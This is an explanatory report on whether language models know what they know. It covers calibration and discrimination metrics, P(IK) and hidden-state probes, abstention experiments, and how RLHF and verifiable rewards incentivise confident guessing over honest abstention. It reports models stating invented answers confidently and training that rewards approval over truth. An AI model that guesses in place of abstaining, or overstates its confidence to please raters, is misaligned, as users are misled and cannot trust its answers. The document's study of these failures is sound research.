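# Training language models to know what they know: the limits of human feedback and the alternatives

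## What does it mean for a language model to know what it knows?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions. They usually give a fluent answer whether or not they learned the relevant fact in training. In this report, self-knowledge means a model's ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly, not consciousness or knowledge of how the model is built.

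In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). It replied "Of course!" and gave the meaning as "Perfect Guard Group Buy". ChatGPT and Claude invented other meanings. Geneticists know PGGB as the PanGenome Graph Builder, software that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues wrote for comparing many genomes at once (*Building pangenome graphs*, 2024). DeepSeek should have said it didn't know, or asked where the user had seen the letters. Declining to answer in this way is called abstention.

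A confidence level for each answer would also have helped, provided it had good calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right. With perfect calibration, answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

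### Ten answers, scored

Suppose model A answers ten questions and gets six right. It states a confidence of 0.9 for five of its answers and 0.5 for the other five. Model B gives the same answers but states a confidence of 0.6, its average accuracy, for each one.

| Answer | Outcome | A's confidence | A's squared error | B's confidence | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
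| 2 | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 3 | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 4 | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 6 | right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 7 | right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Mean | 0.6 right | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

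Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Model A was right on four of its five answers at 0.9 confidence and two of its five at 0.5, so both gaps are 0.1 and its ECE is 0.10. Model B's answers form a single group whose confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is zero.

By that measure B is perfect, but it doesn't help anyone identify the four wrong answers. There are 24 ways to pair one of the six right answers with one of the four wrong ones. Model A ranks 12 of these pairs correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 backwards. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Model B ties on all 24 and scores 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same constant 0.6 to show that calibration does not imply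 discrimination.

The Brier score is the mean of the squared errors in the table, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and here A wins by 0.21 to 0.24. The reason becomes visible when the score is split into three parts, following a 1973 result from weather forecasting:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, which here gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. So A scores 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21, and B scores 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model A has the lower, better score because sorting its answers into groups of differing accuracy lowers its score by more than its poor calibration raises it.

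Something close to model B occurs in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared ways of measuring confidence on 842 questions put to small Qwen2.5 models. Stated confidence, after calibration, had a better ECE than agreement among repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. But its resolution was half as large, and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). These models are small and now old, so the figures may not hold for current systems, but a low ECE alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge in a model of any size.

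The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model assigns it probability q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest at q = p. With p = 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 at q = 0.7 and 0.30 at q = 1. This property makes proper scoring rules attractive as training rewards.

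### Where confidence can be read

So far, we have taken confidence from a table. A real model's confidence can be measured in several ways, which sometimes give different results.

One measure of a model's confidence is its token probabilities. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, start from the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean, so that long answers don't score lower just because of their length. These probabilities depend on whatever text comes before the answer. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only that text. Average AUROC was 0.57 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had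 originally produced it. Stated confidence scored 0.70 on the same answers, so token probabilities did worse than stated confidence in the first case and better in the second. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) also notes that some commercial interfaces do not return token probabilities.

Verbalised confidence avoids that problem, since anyone can ask a model how sure it is, but the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. Ghosh and colleagues asked in three ways: for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a choice between answering and passing under a stated points system. The rank correlations between the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, below the 0.60 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for treating them as the same thing. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90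 or higher, yet the same model passed on about 27% of those questions when it had the option.

Confidence can instead be estimated from a model's behaviour, by checking whether its answers to the same question agree. Generation involves chance, so these answers can differ from run to run. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, sampled 20 more answers to each question and took the share that did not contradict the original as the model's confidence. Confidence estimated from behaviour like this is called intrinsic confidence. The method takes a lot of computation, and it measures how stable the answers are, so a model that repeats the same misconception 20 times receives the maximum confidence score.

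Finally, we can look at whether a model chooses to answer or abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining scores 0, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty and raised it as far as 100, but the models still answered almost every question. When the researchers applied the threshold rule to the models' own stated confidences, every model's score on a very hard exam improved, but the scores were still below the zero that a model would get by always abstaining.

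Other experiments found more sensitivity. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the prompt, four leading models of late 2025 abstained more as the penalty rose. But they still abstained too little, and at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored worse than if they had always abstained. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models first answered questions and later could abstain on the same ones. Every model abstained more often on questions it had first answered wrong, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The choice to abstain therefore carries some information about correctness, though models use it poorly.

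### Factual and faithful calibration

Factual calibration compares a model's expressed confidence with the truth, as ECE does. Faithful calibration compares it with the model's intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is true. The 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues scores faithfulness as 1 minus the average gap between expressed and intrinsic confidence. For answers in ordinary prose, expressed confidence is the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone, so "I think he was born in 1961" counts as less decisive than "He was born in 1961".

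The ten answers above show how a model can have perfect factual calibration without perfect faithfulness, or the reverse. Suppose that repeated sampling gives an intrinsic confidence of 1.0 on answers 1 to 5, where every sample agrees, and 0.2 on answers 6 to 10. Model B's stated confidence is 0.6 throughout. Its factual calibration is perfect, but each stated confidence is 0.4 away from the intrinsic confidence, so its faithfulness is only 0.6. Model C gives the same answers, with a stated confidence of 1.0 for the first five and 0.2 for the rest. Its faithfulness is 1, but its accuracy is 80% on the first five and 40% on the rest, so its ECE is 0.20.

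In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is the more attainable goal, since everything it requires is already inside the model. A faithful model would still make "honest mistakes", wrong answers that it gives consistently. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) similarly leaves the accuracy of a model's beliefs to earlier training, then uses a light extra round of training to make the model communicate them faithfully. This division is sensible as engineering, but it does little to help a user who receives an honest mistake, because a faithful model states that wrong answer with full confidence.

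### What each stage of training rewards

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and each stage pushes confidence in its own direction.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token at each position in a text. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule. If a phrase continues with "Tuesday" in 30% of cases, the model gets the lowest average loss by giving "Tuesday" a probability of 0.3. Pretraining therefore rewards matching the frequencies of the text and tends to produce calibrated predictions of text, which means that a falsehood people often write also gets a high probability.

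Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to a much smaller set of example answers. When people write the examples, SFT is also called behaviour cloning. The loss rewards the model for reproducing what the demonstrator wrote, whether or not the model already knew the facts, which is one reason human examples teach self-knowledge badly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces imitation with preference. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. For a prompt x with preferred answer a and rejected answer b, the standard pairwise loss is

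loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that people prefer a. With equal scores the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. When a leads by 2 points, the prediction is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. What earns reward is predicted human approval, and truth counts only as far as it swayed the people comparing. Only differences enter the loss, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. "I don't know" has no fixed value in this scheme. It is worth whatever raters thought of it beside the alternative.

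Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human raters with an automatic check, such as comparing a final number with an answer key, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and abstaining gets the same reward as a mistake. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, while an honest "I don't know" has an expected reward of zero.

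### Why a calibrated model still makes mistakes

Calibration describes errors without removing them. A hundred answers given at a well-calibrated 80% will include about twenty wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues prove a stronger result for pretrained models, which is that a calibrated model must make errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if its training text contains no falsehoods. They use the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. When the model generates text, its error rate is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus a small correction and any miscalibration. The classifier does well on spelling because spelling follows rules, so the bound there is low. But a model can't infer a birthday it has never seen from the rest of its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once,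 the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result extends a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not allow for abstention.

"Calibrated" here refers to the probabilities the model gives to pieces of text, and a chatbot can depart from those. A 2025 version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), describes a simple system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to the rest. This system never errs, and the theorem does not apply to it because its output no longer matches the text it came from. Errors of this kind are inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining, and later training can in principle replace them with abstentions.

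The share of correct answers a model loses by abstaining to reduce its errors depends on its discrimination. Yona and colleagues (2026) review studies in which AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, the same as model A's. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still lost about 28%. The loss fell below 5% only when AUROC was 0.95 or higher, and no method that they knew of had reached that level on questions that depend on knowledge.

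## Does a model already hold information about what it knows?

Studies usually find an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. How to improve it depends on whether the model already holds information about which questions it can answer. If it does, training only has to bring that information out, and a few thousand examples might be enough. Otherwise, training has to create the information, for instance by grading the model's answers to a great many questions so that it learns where it fails. It isn't obvious that a model would already hold this information, since the pretraining text doesn't record what that model has learned.

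### P(True) and P(IK)

Most later work on this question starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, tested four pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

For their first measure, P(True), the researchers have the model answer a question, then show it the question and its answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples helped mostly with calibration and much less with AUROC. Answers from small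 models were easier to judge than answers from large ones, whichever model did the judging. A model's own answers are therefore hard for it to judge, because its errors are ones it already treats as plausible.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, made before it proposes any answer, of the probability that it will get a question right. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They gave the model an extra output that produces a single probability, and trained the whole model to predict these labels. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86.

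Transfer to other tasks was weaker. The table gives results for the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming together. Neither training set included the school maths problems.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
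| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On story completion, the trivia-trained P(IK) had a Brier score worse than 0.25, which is the score a constant confidence of 0.5 always gets. It was low on nearly every item, including the ones the model could complete. On arithmetic, it ranked the problems very well but had a mediocre Brier score. Larger models transferred better, and so did models trained on more varied tasks, as the last row shows.

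P(IK) also changed when the prompt included relevant information. It was 18% for an obscure question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%, although training had used only questions without accompanying text.

An outsider could have made the same adjustment, since a question is plainly easier with the article at hand. To check whether P(IK) measures more than general difficulty, the researchers trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, each on its own results. The models had the same design but different pretraining data. Each predicted its own knowledge slightly better than the other's. On 650 trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On 826 questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.48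 and A's was 0.41.

The training labels alone might explain this, because each model had learned from its own record. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained each model on the other's record. When predicting what B knew, the model that started as B reached an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 for the model that started as A. When predicting what A knew, both reached 0.863, so only one of the two comparisons showed an advantage for a model predicting its own knowledge.

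### Good discrimination beside poor calibration

Models have changed a great deal since 2022, and nearly all now go through reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues tested five open models on seven tasks. For tasks with fixed labels, they measured confidence by dividing the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all permitted labels. For open answers, they used a shortened P(True), in which they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

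| Model | Accuracy, seven tasks | AUROC, seven tasks | ECE, seven tasks | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 | 54.2% | 0.829 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.4% | 0.810 | 0.116 | 73.0% | 0.859 | 0.181 |
| Gemma3 4B | 72.1% | 0.749 | 0.256 | 53.4% | 0.775 | 0.411 |
| Gemma3 12B | 81.7% | 0.786 | 0.159 | 72.0% | 0.814 | 0.231 |
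| GLM4 9B | 77.3% | 0.792 | 0.111 | 60.5% | 0.748 | 0.315 |

These models rank their answers fairly well, but their confidence scores are inaccurate. On TriviaQA, Gemma3 4B's confidence was off by 41 percentage points on average, yet a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in more than three quarters of pairs. GLM4 had the lowest average ECE only because of the tasks with fixed labels, where its ECE was below 0.09. On open answers, its ECE ranged from 0.14 to 0.32.

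Poor calibration of this sort is easy to fix. A set of graded answers can be used to rescale the model's confidences while keeping them in the same order, which leaves AUROC unchanged. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, rescaled the confidences of OpenAI's GPT-4o in this way with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The rescaled probabilities had an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90. A high ECE therefore doesn't indicate that information is missing. A low AUROC is more worrying, because this kind of rescaling can't raise it.

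### Probes on hidden states

A model may also hold information that does not appear in its output. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to predict whether the model's answer will be right.

Probes often work before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used the hidden state at the last token of a programming task to predict whether the model's code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. A probe's advantage depends heavily on the baseline, though. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe applied 48 tokens into the model's reasoning, before any answer, had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52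 for simple surface features. Across questions, however, the hidden states did not beat every predictor based on the visible text.

There is little evidence for a single "truth signal" that works for every subject, though one would be very useful for training. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that probes generalise only between tasks that need similar skills. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on one question set and applied them unchanged to others. For a Llama model, the probes' average advantage over always guessing the more common outcome fell only from 18.9 to 15.2 percentage points. For Gemma and Qwen models, the transferred probes did worse on average than that constant guess. Gemma's probes had a larger advantage than Llama's on their original question sets, so a probe's success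 on one set is a poor predictor of its success on others.

### Could an outside observer do as well?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that models have any special information about themselves. Questions about obscure sports statistics are harder than questions about capital cities, and anyone who has learned this pattern, including the model, can predict many of the model's failures without checking whether the model remembers the answer. The dispute is about privileged access, meaning information about a model's own state that an observer couldn't obtain from the question and the model's track record.

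Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well the question alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They used Sentence-BERT, a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters and very little factual knowledge, to predict which questions Llama-3-8B would get right. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six question sets. It was highest on ParaRel, where Llama's accuracy varies greatly by subject. A probe on Llama's hidden states reached 0.89 there, only 0.06 higher. When the training and test questions came from different subjects, Sentence-BERT fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70. On another set, Explain, the same change cut the probe's lead over Sentence-BERT from 0.15 to 0.07.

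Some of the probe's success therefore remains, but after this subtraction, everything a tiny embedding model missed still counts in Llama's favor. Another large language model would be a fairer comparison. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen judged both models better, probably because it knew more of the material. When they saw only the questions, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

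That second result is weaker than it looks because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a constant prediction of "right" would have scored about the same as either model. A test on which neither predictor beats a constant can't reveal much private knowledge. Another of their experiments supports the sceptical case better. They trained a small Qwen model on graded answers from eight models, and it predicted Llama3.1-8B's successes with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 when trained on Llama's answers alone. Other models' successes and failures evidently carry a lot of information about what Llama will get right.

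This overlap between models could also hide any privileged access a model has. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on another model's, for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across full question sets, the model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage. But the models got the same factual questions right or wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe that detected the other model's success would usually be correct about the first model too. The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, as Kadavath and colleagues had done on a smaller scale.

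On factual questions, the model's own hidden states now did better in all nine combinations of model and question set. Their advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits a signal that comes from retrieving facts. In mathematics they had no advantage, even on the disagreements. The difficulty of a maths problem seems to depend mostly on the problem itself, while models differ in which facts they have absorbed.

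This is the best evidence for privileged access to factual knowledge, but the effect is small. With a 32-billion-parameter model added to the comparison, the lead in AUROC averaged over layers was between 0.015 and 0.034. Judging from the reported percentages, the winning probes scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, not much better than chance. Difficulty shared by the models can't help a probe on questions where they split, and little signal is left without it. This may not matter for ordinary questions on familiar subjects, since confidence based on public cues can still be calibrated, but it does matter when the subject changes and those cues stop working, as they did on ParaRel.

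Research on other kinds of self-prediction is just as divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, contrasts two experiments. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models with questions about grammar and word prediction, without training them to predict themselves. Each model's replies matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of other models.

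Two studies from 2026 also disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's explanations of its answers helped outsiders predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and found that the other model predicted a model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The second design is stricter because both predictors learn from identical evidence.

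Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires privileged access and also a representation of the model's own state, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". They revisited an experiment in which models had apparently detected when researchers tampered with their hidden states. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and four open models often reported tampering in those trials too. The models were probably reacting to something unusual, whatever its source. Self-knowledge in this report's sense doesn't require that kind of introspection. A model has self-knowledge if its confidence rises and falls with the strength of its recall, even if it never represents the fact that it is recalling anything.

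### Do models act on the information?

A probe can find a signal that the model never uses. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) borrowed a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a test. In the Delegate Game, the model and a simulated teammate each answer 50 questions, and the model learns how well the teammate did. The model then decides whether to answer each new question or delegate it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. A model with usable self-knowledge should keep the questions it can answer and delegate the others.

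Ackerman compared these choices with whether the model had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test. The analysis controlled for surface cues such as topic, question length and human ratings of difficulty, and, where possible, for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, many of the 17 models' choices still correlated with correctness, but the highest partial correlation was 0.3. Replacing correctness with the model's uncertainty over the answer options in the earlier test raised the maximum to nearly 0.5. Newer models tended to do better.

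Public cues often had at least as much influence on the choice, and the models used them badly. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better partner would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Some models were also reluctant to delegate even to a perfect teammate, so a poor score can reflect a habit from later training as well as missing information. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the upward trend suggests that current ones would do better.

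In a companion test, the Second Chance Game, the model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and must give a different one. A model that could predict its own answer would avoid it every time. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Three OpenAI models improved on both question sets in a way that Ackerman couldn't attribute to random choice, implausible options or added noise. These models were not the best at delegating, which suggests that predicting an answer and judging one's chances are separate skills.

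Kumaran and colleagues offer stronger evidence that confidence drives the decision to abstain. They measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty, the availability of relevant documents or the question's text. The comparison didn't include another capable language model, so it doesn't settle the dispute over privileged access.

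They then intervened in Google's Gemma 3 27B by taking the average difference between its hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and adding or subtracting it while the model processed new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the low-confidence extreme and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found a similar effect in the newer Gemma 4 31B, using only the part of the hidden state that was specific to stated confidence. Both models therefore have an internal signal that influences whether they answer.

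It is less clear how closely that signal is related to being right. When Gemma answered a third of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 53.7% when it answered almost all of them. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of questions, but this raised its accuracy only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so they could have been used to select a much better set of answers to keep. GPT-4o used little of this information when deciding whether to abstain, and training should be able to fix that kind of failure.

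### Errors that hidden states don't reveal

Other failures look harder to fix. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, and are a much weaker sign of whether that knowledge is true. Probes can detect answers that a model invents without drawing on associated knowledge, because the hidden states behind them form a distinctive cluster. But when the model recalls a wrong association, its hidden states largely overlap with those behind correct answers, and standard detection methods fail.

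That would explain why the privileged signal in Ashuach and colleagues' study appears for facts and grows through the layers, and why it is so limited. Training can teach a model to say "I don't know" when recall fails, because the model has an internal signal to draw on. When the model recalls a falsehood as easily as a fact, training has to add outside information, either by correcting the belief or by showing the model where its recall tends to be wrong.

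## Why do human demonstrations and ratings say so little about what a model knows?

To turn a model's internal signals into honest answers, developers need training data that depends on what that model knows. Human demonstrations and ratings provide little such data. People who write example answers don't know what the model knows. Raters who compare two answers see what the model produced, but each comparison reveals very little about what it knows, and some of the judgements are wrong.

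### Copying someone who knows more

A person who writes example answers for fine-tuning decides whether to answer, hedge or look something up based on what they know, and the model learns to do each as often as the person did. If the model knows different things, it learns a level of confidence that fits the person's knowledge instead of its own.

Suppose the demonstrators answer questions about where minor poets grew up. They know the answers, so they write sentences like "She grew up in Leeds" and never "I don't know". The model hasn't learned where one of these poets grew up, and the best it can infer is a 50% chance of Leeds, 30% of York and 20% of Hull. Its training loss is lowest when it assigns these probabilities to the demonstrator's possible answers. When it generates an answer, it therefore picks one of the three cities with these probabilities and states it as confidently as the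 demonstrators, who knew the answers. If its probabilities are accurate, it is right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²).

In general, let h stand for something the demonstrator knew and the model doesn't. The model that best imitates the demonstrator follows

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | h) × P(h)

with the sum running over every possible value of h. Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to drawing one value of h from the model's own guesses and then answering as if the model had observed it. The token probabilities are still calibrated as predictions of what a demonstrator would write. The wording isn't, because the demonstrators had no reason to express doubt.

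Developers could avoid this by giving the model everything the demonstrator knew, but most of that knowledge is never written down, and they get no warning when a piece is missing. The same problem arises with skills. A person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, and a model that copies this person will use one too rarely if its own arithmetic is worse. A model that knows more than the demonstrator will instead decline questions it could have answered, which is less dangerous but makes it look less capable than it is. The same model can make both mistakes in different subjects, and making it more capable doesn't solve this, because its knowledge still won't match the demonstrator's.

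John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to factual questions in a 2023 talk. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning a procedure for reading answers off it. If a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to report what it has. If another example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph doesn't contain *Solo*, the model learns to produce a title anyway. Both examples are correct, and the person who wrote them can't tell which one does harm. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model learns from a stronger model's answers.

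Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes two things a model might learn from the *Solo* example. It might memorise the title, which is harmless but doesn't help it with other questions. Or it might generalise, which is normally the aim of training, but here that would mean learning to make things up. Goldberg adds that a model trained on a stronger model's answers may also learn to abstain from questions the stronger model couldn't answer, even if it knows the answers itself.

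Some of Goldberg's readers objected. One pointed out that fine-tuning usually adjusts the whole model, so training on the *Solo* example might just teach it the missing fact. Another cited OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which the model trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than the one trained further with human feedback. A third replied that this held only for the largest model. Goldberg's argument was plausible in 2023, but it needed a controlled test.

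### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues asked PaLM 2, a Google model, each of their questions 170 times, using ten different sets of worked examples. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. By this test, 36% of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and correct answers that were the same size but had different shares of unknown facts. The fine-tuning sets did not include the test questions, so the model had to answer them from what it already knew.

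The model was slow to learn the unknown facts. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set and was worse at answering new questions. With equal numbers of known and unknown facts, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. A linear formula fitted the results well:

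accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. When half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points, which is close to the drop Gekhman and colleagues observed. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that never appeared in training. In the most extreme case, they trained the model only on unknown facts, and its accuracy on the facts it had originally known best fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

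The researchers took the spread to new kinds of question as a sign that the model was learning to give answers its knowledge doesn't support. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* and rejected it. They first reproduced the effect in small open models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed high when training included only known facts.

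Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model which countries up to a million invented places belong to. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". At a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names but by at most 4 with the identifiers. A habit of answering without knowledge should have caused equal damage with both kinds of name. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names became more similar to real ones in the model's internal representations. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that new facts interfere with similar facts already in the model's memory. When they added a penalty for departing from the outputs of an earlier snapshot of the same model, the original 15-point drop shrank to about 2, and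 the model still learned the new facts.

This is good evidence about why models lose facts they once had, but much weaker evidence about Schulman's claim, which concerns questions the model never could answer. The test set contained only facts that the model had reliably known, and every training example gave an answer. A model could keep all its old knowledge after this training and still make up an answer to every unfamiliar question.

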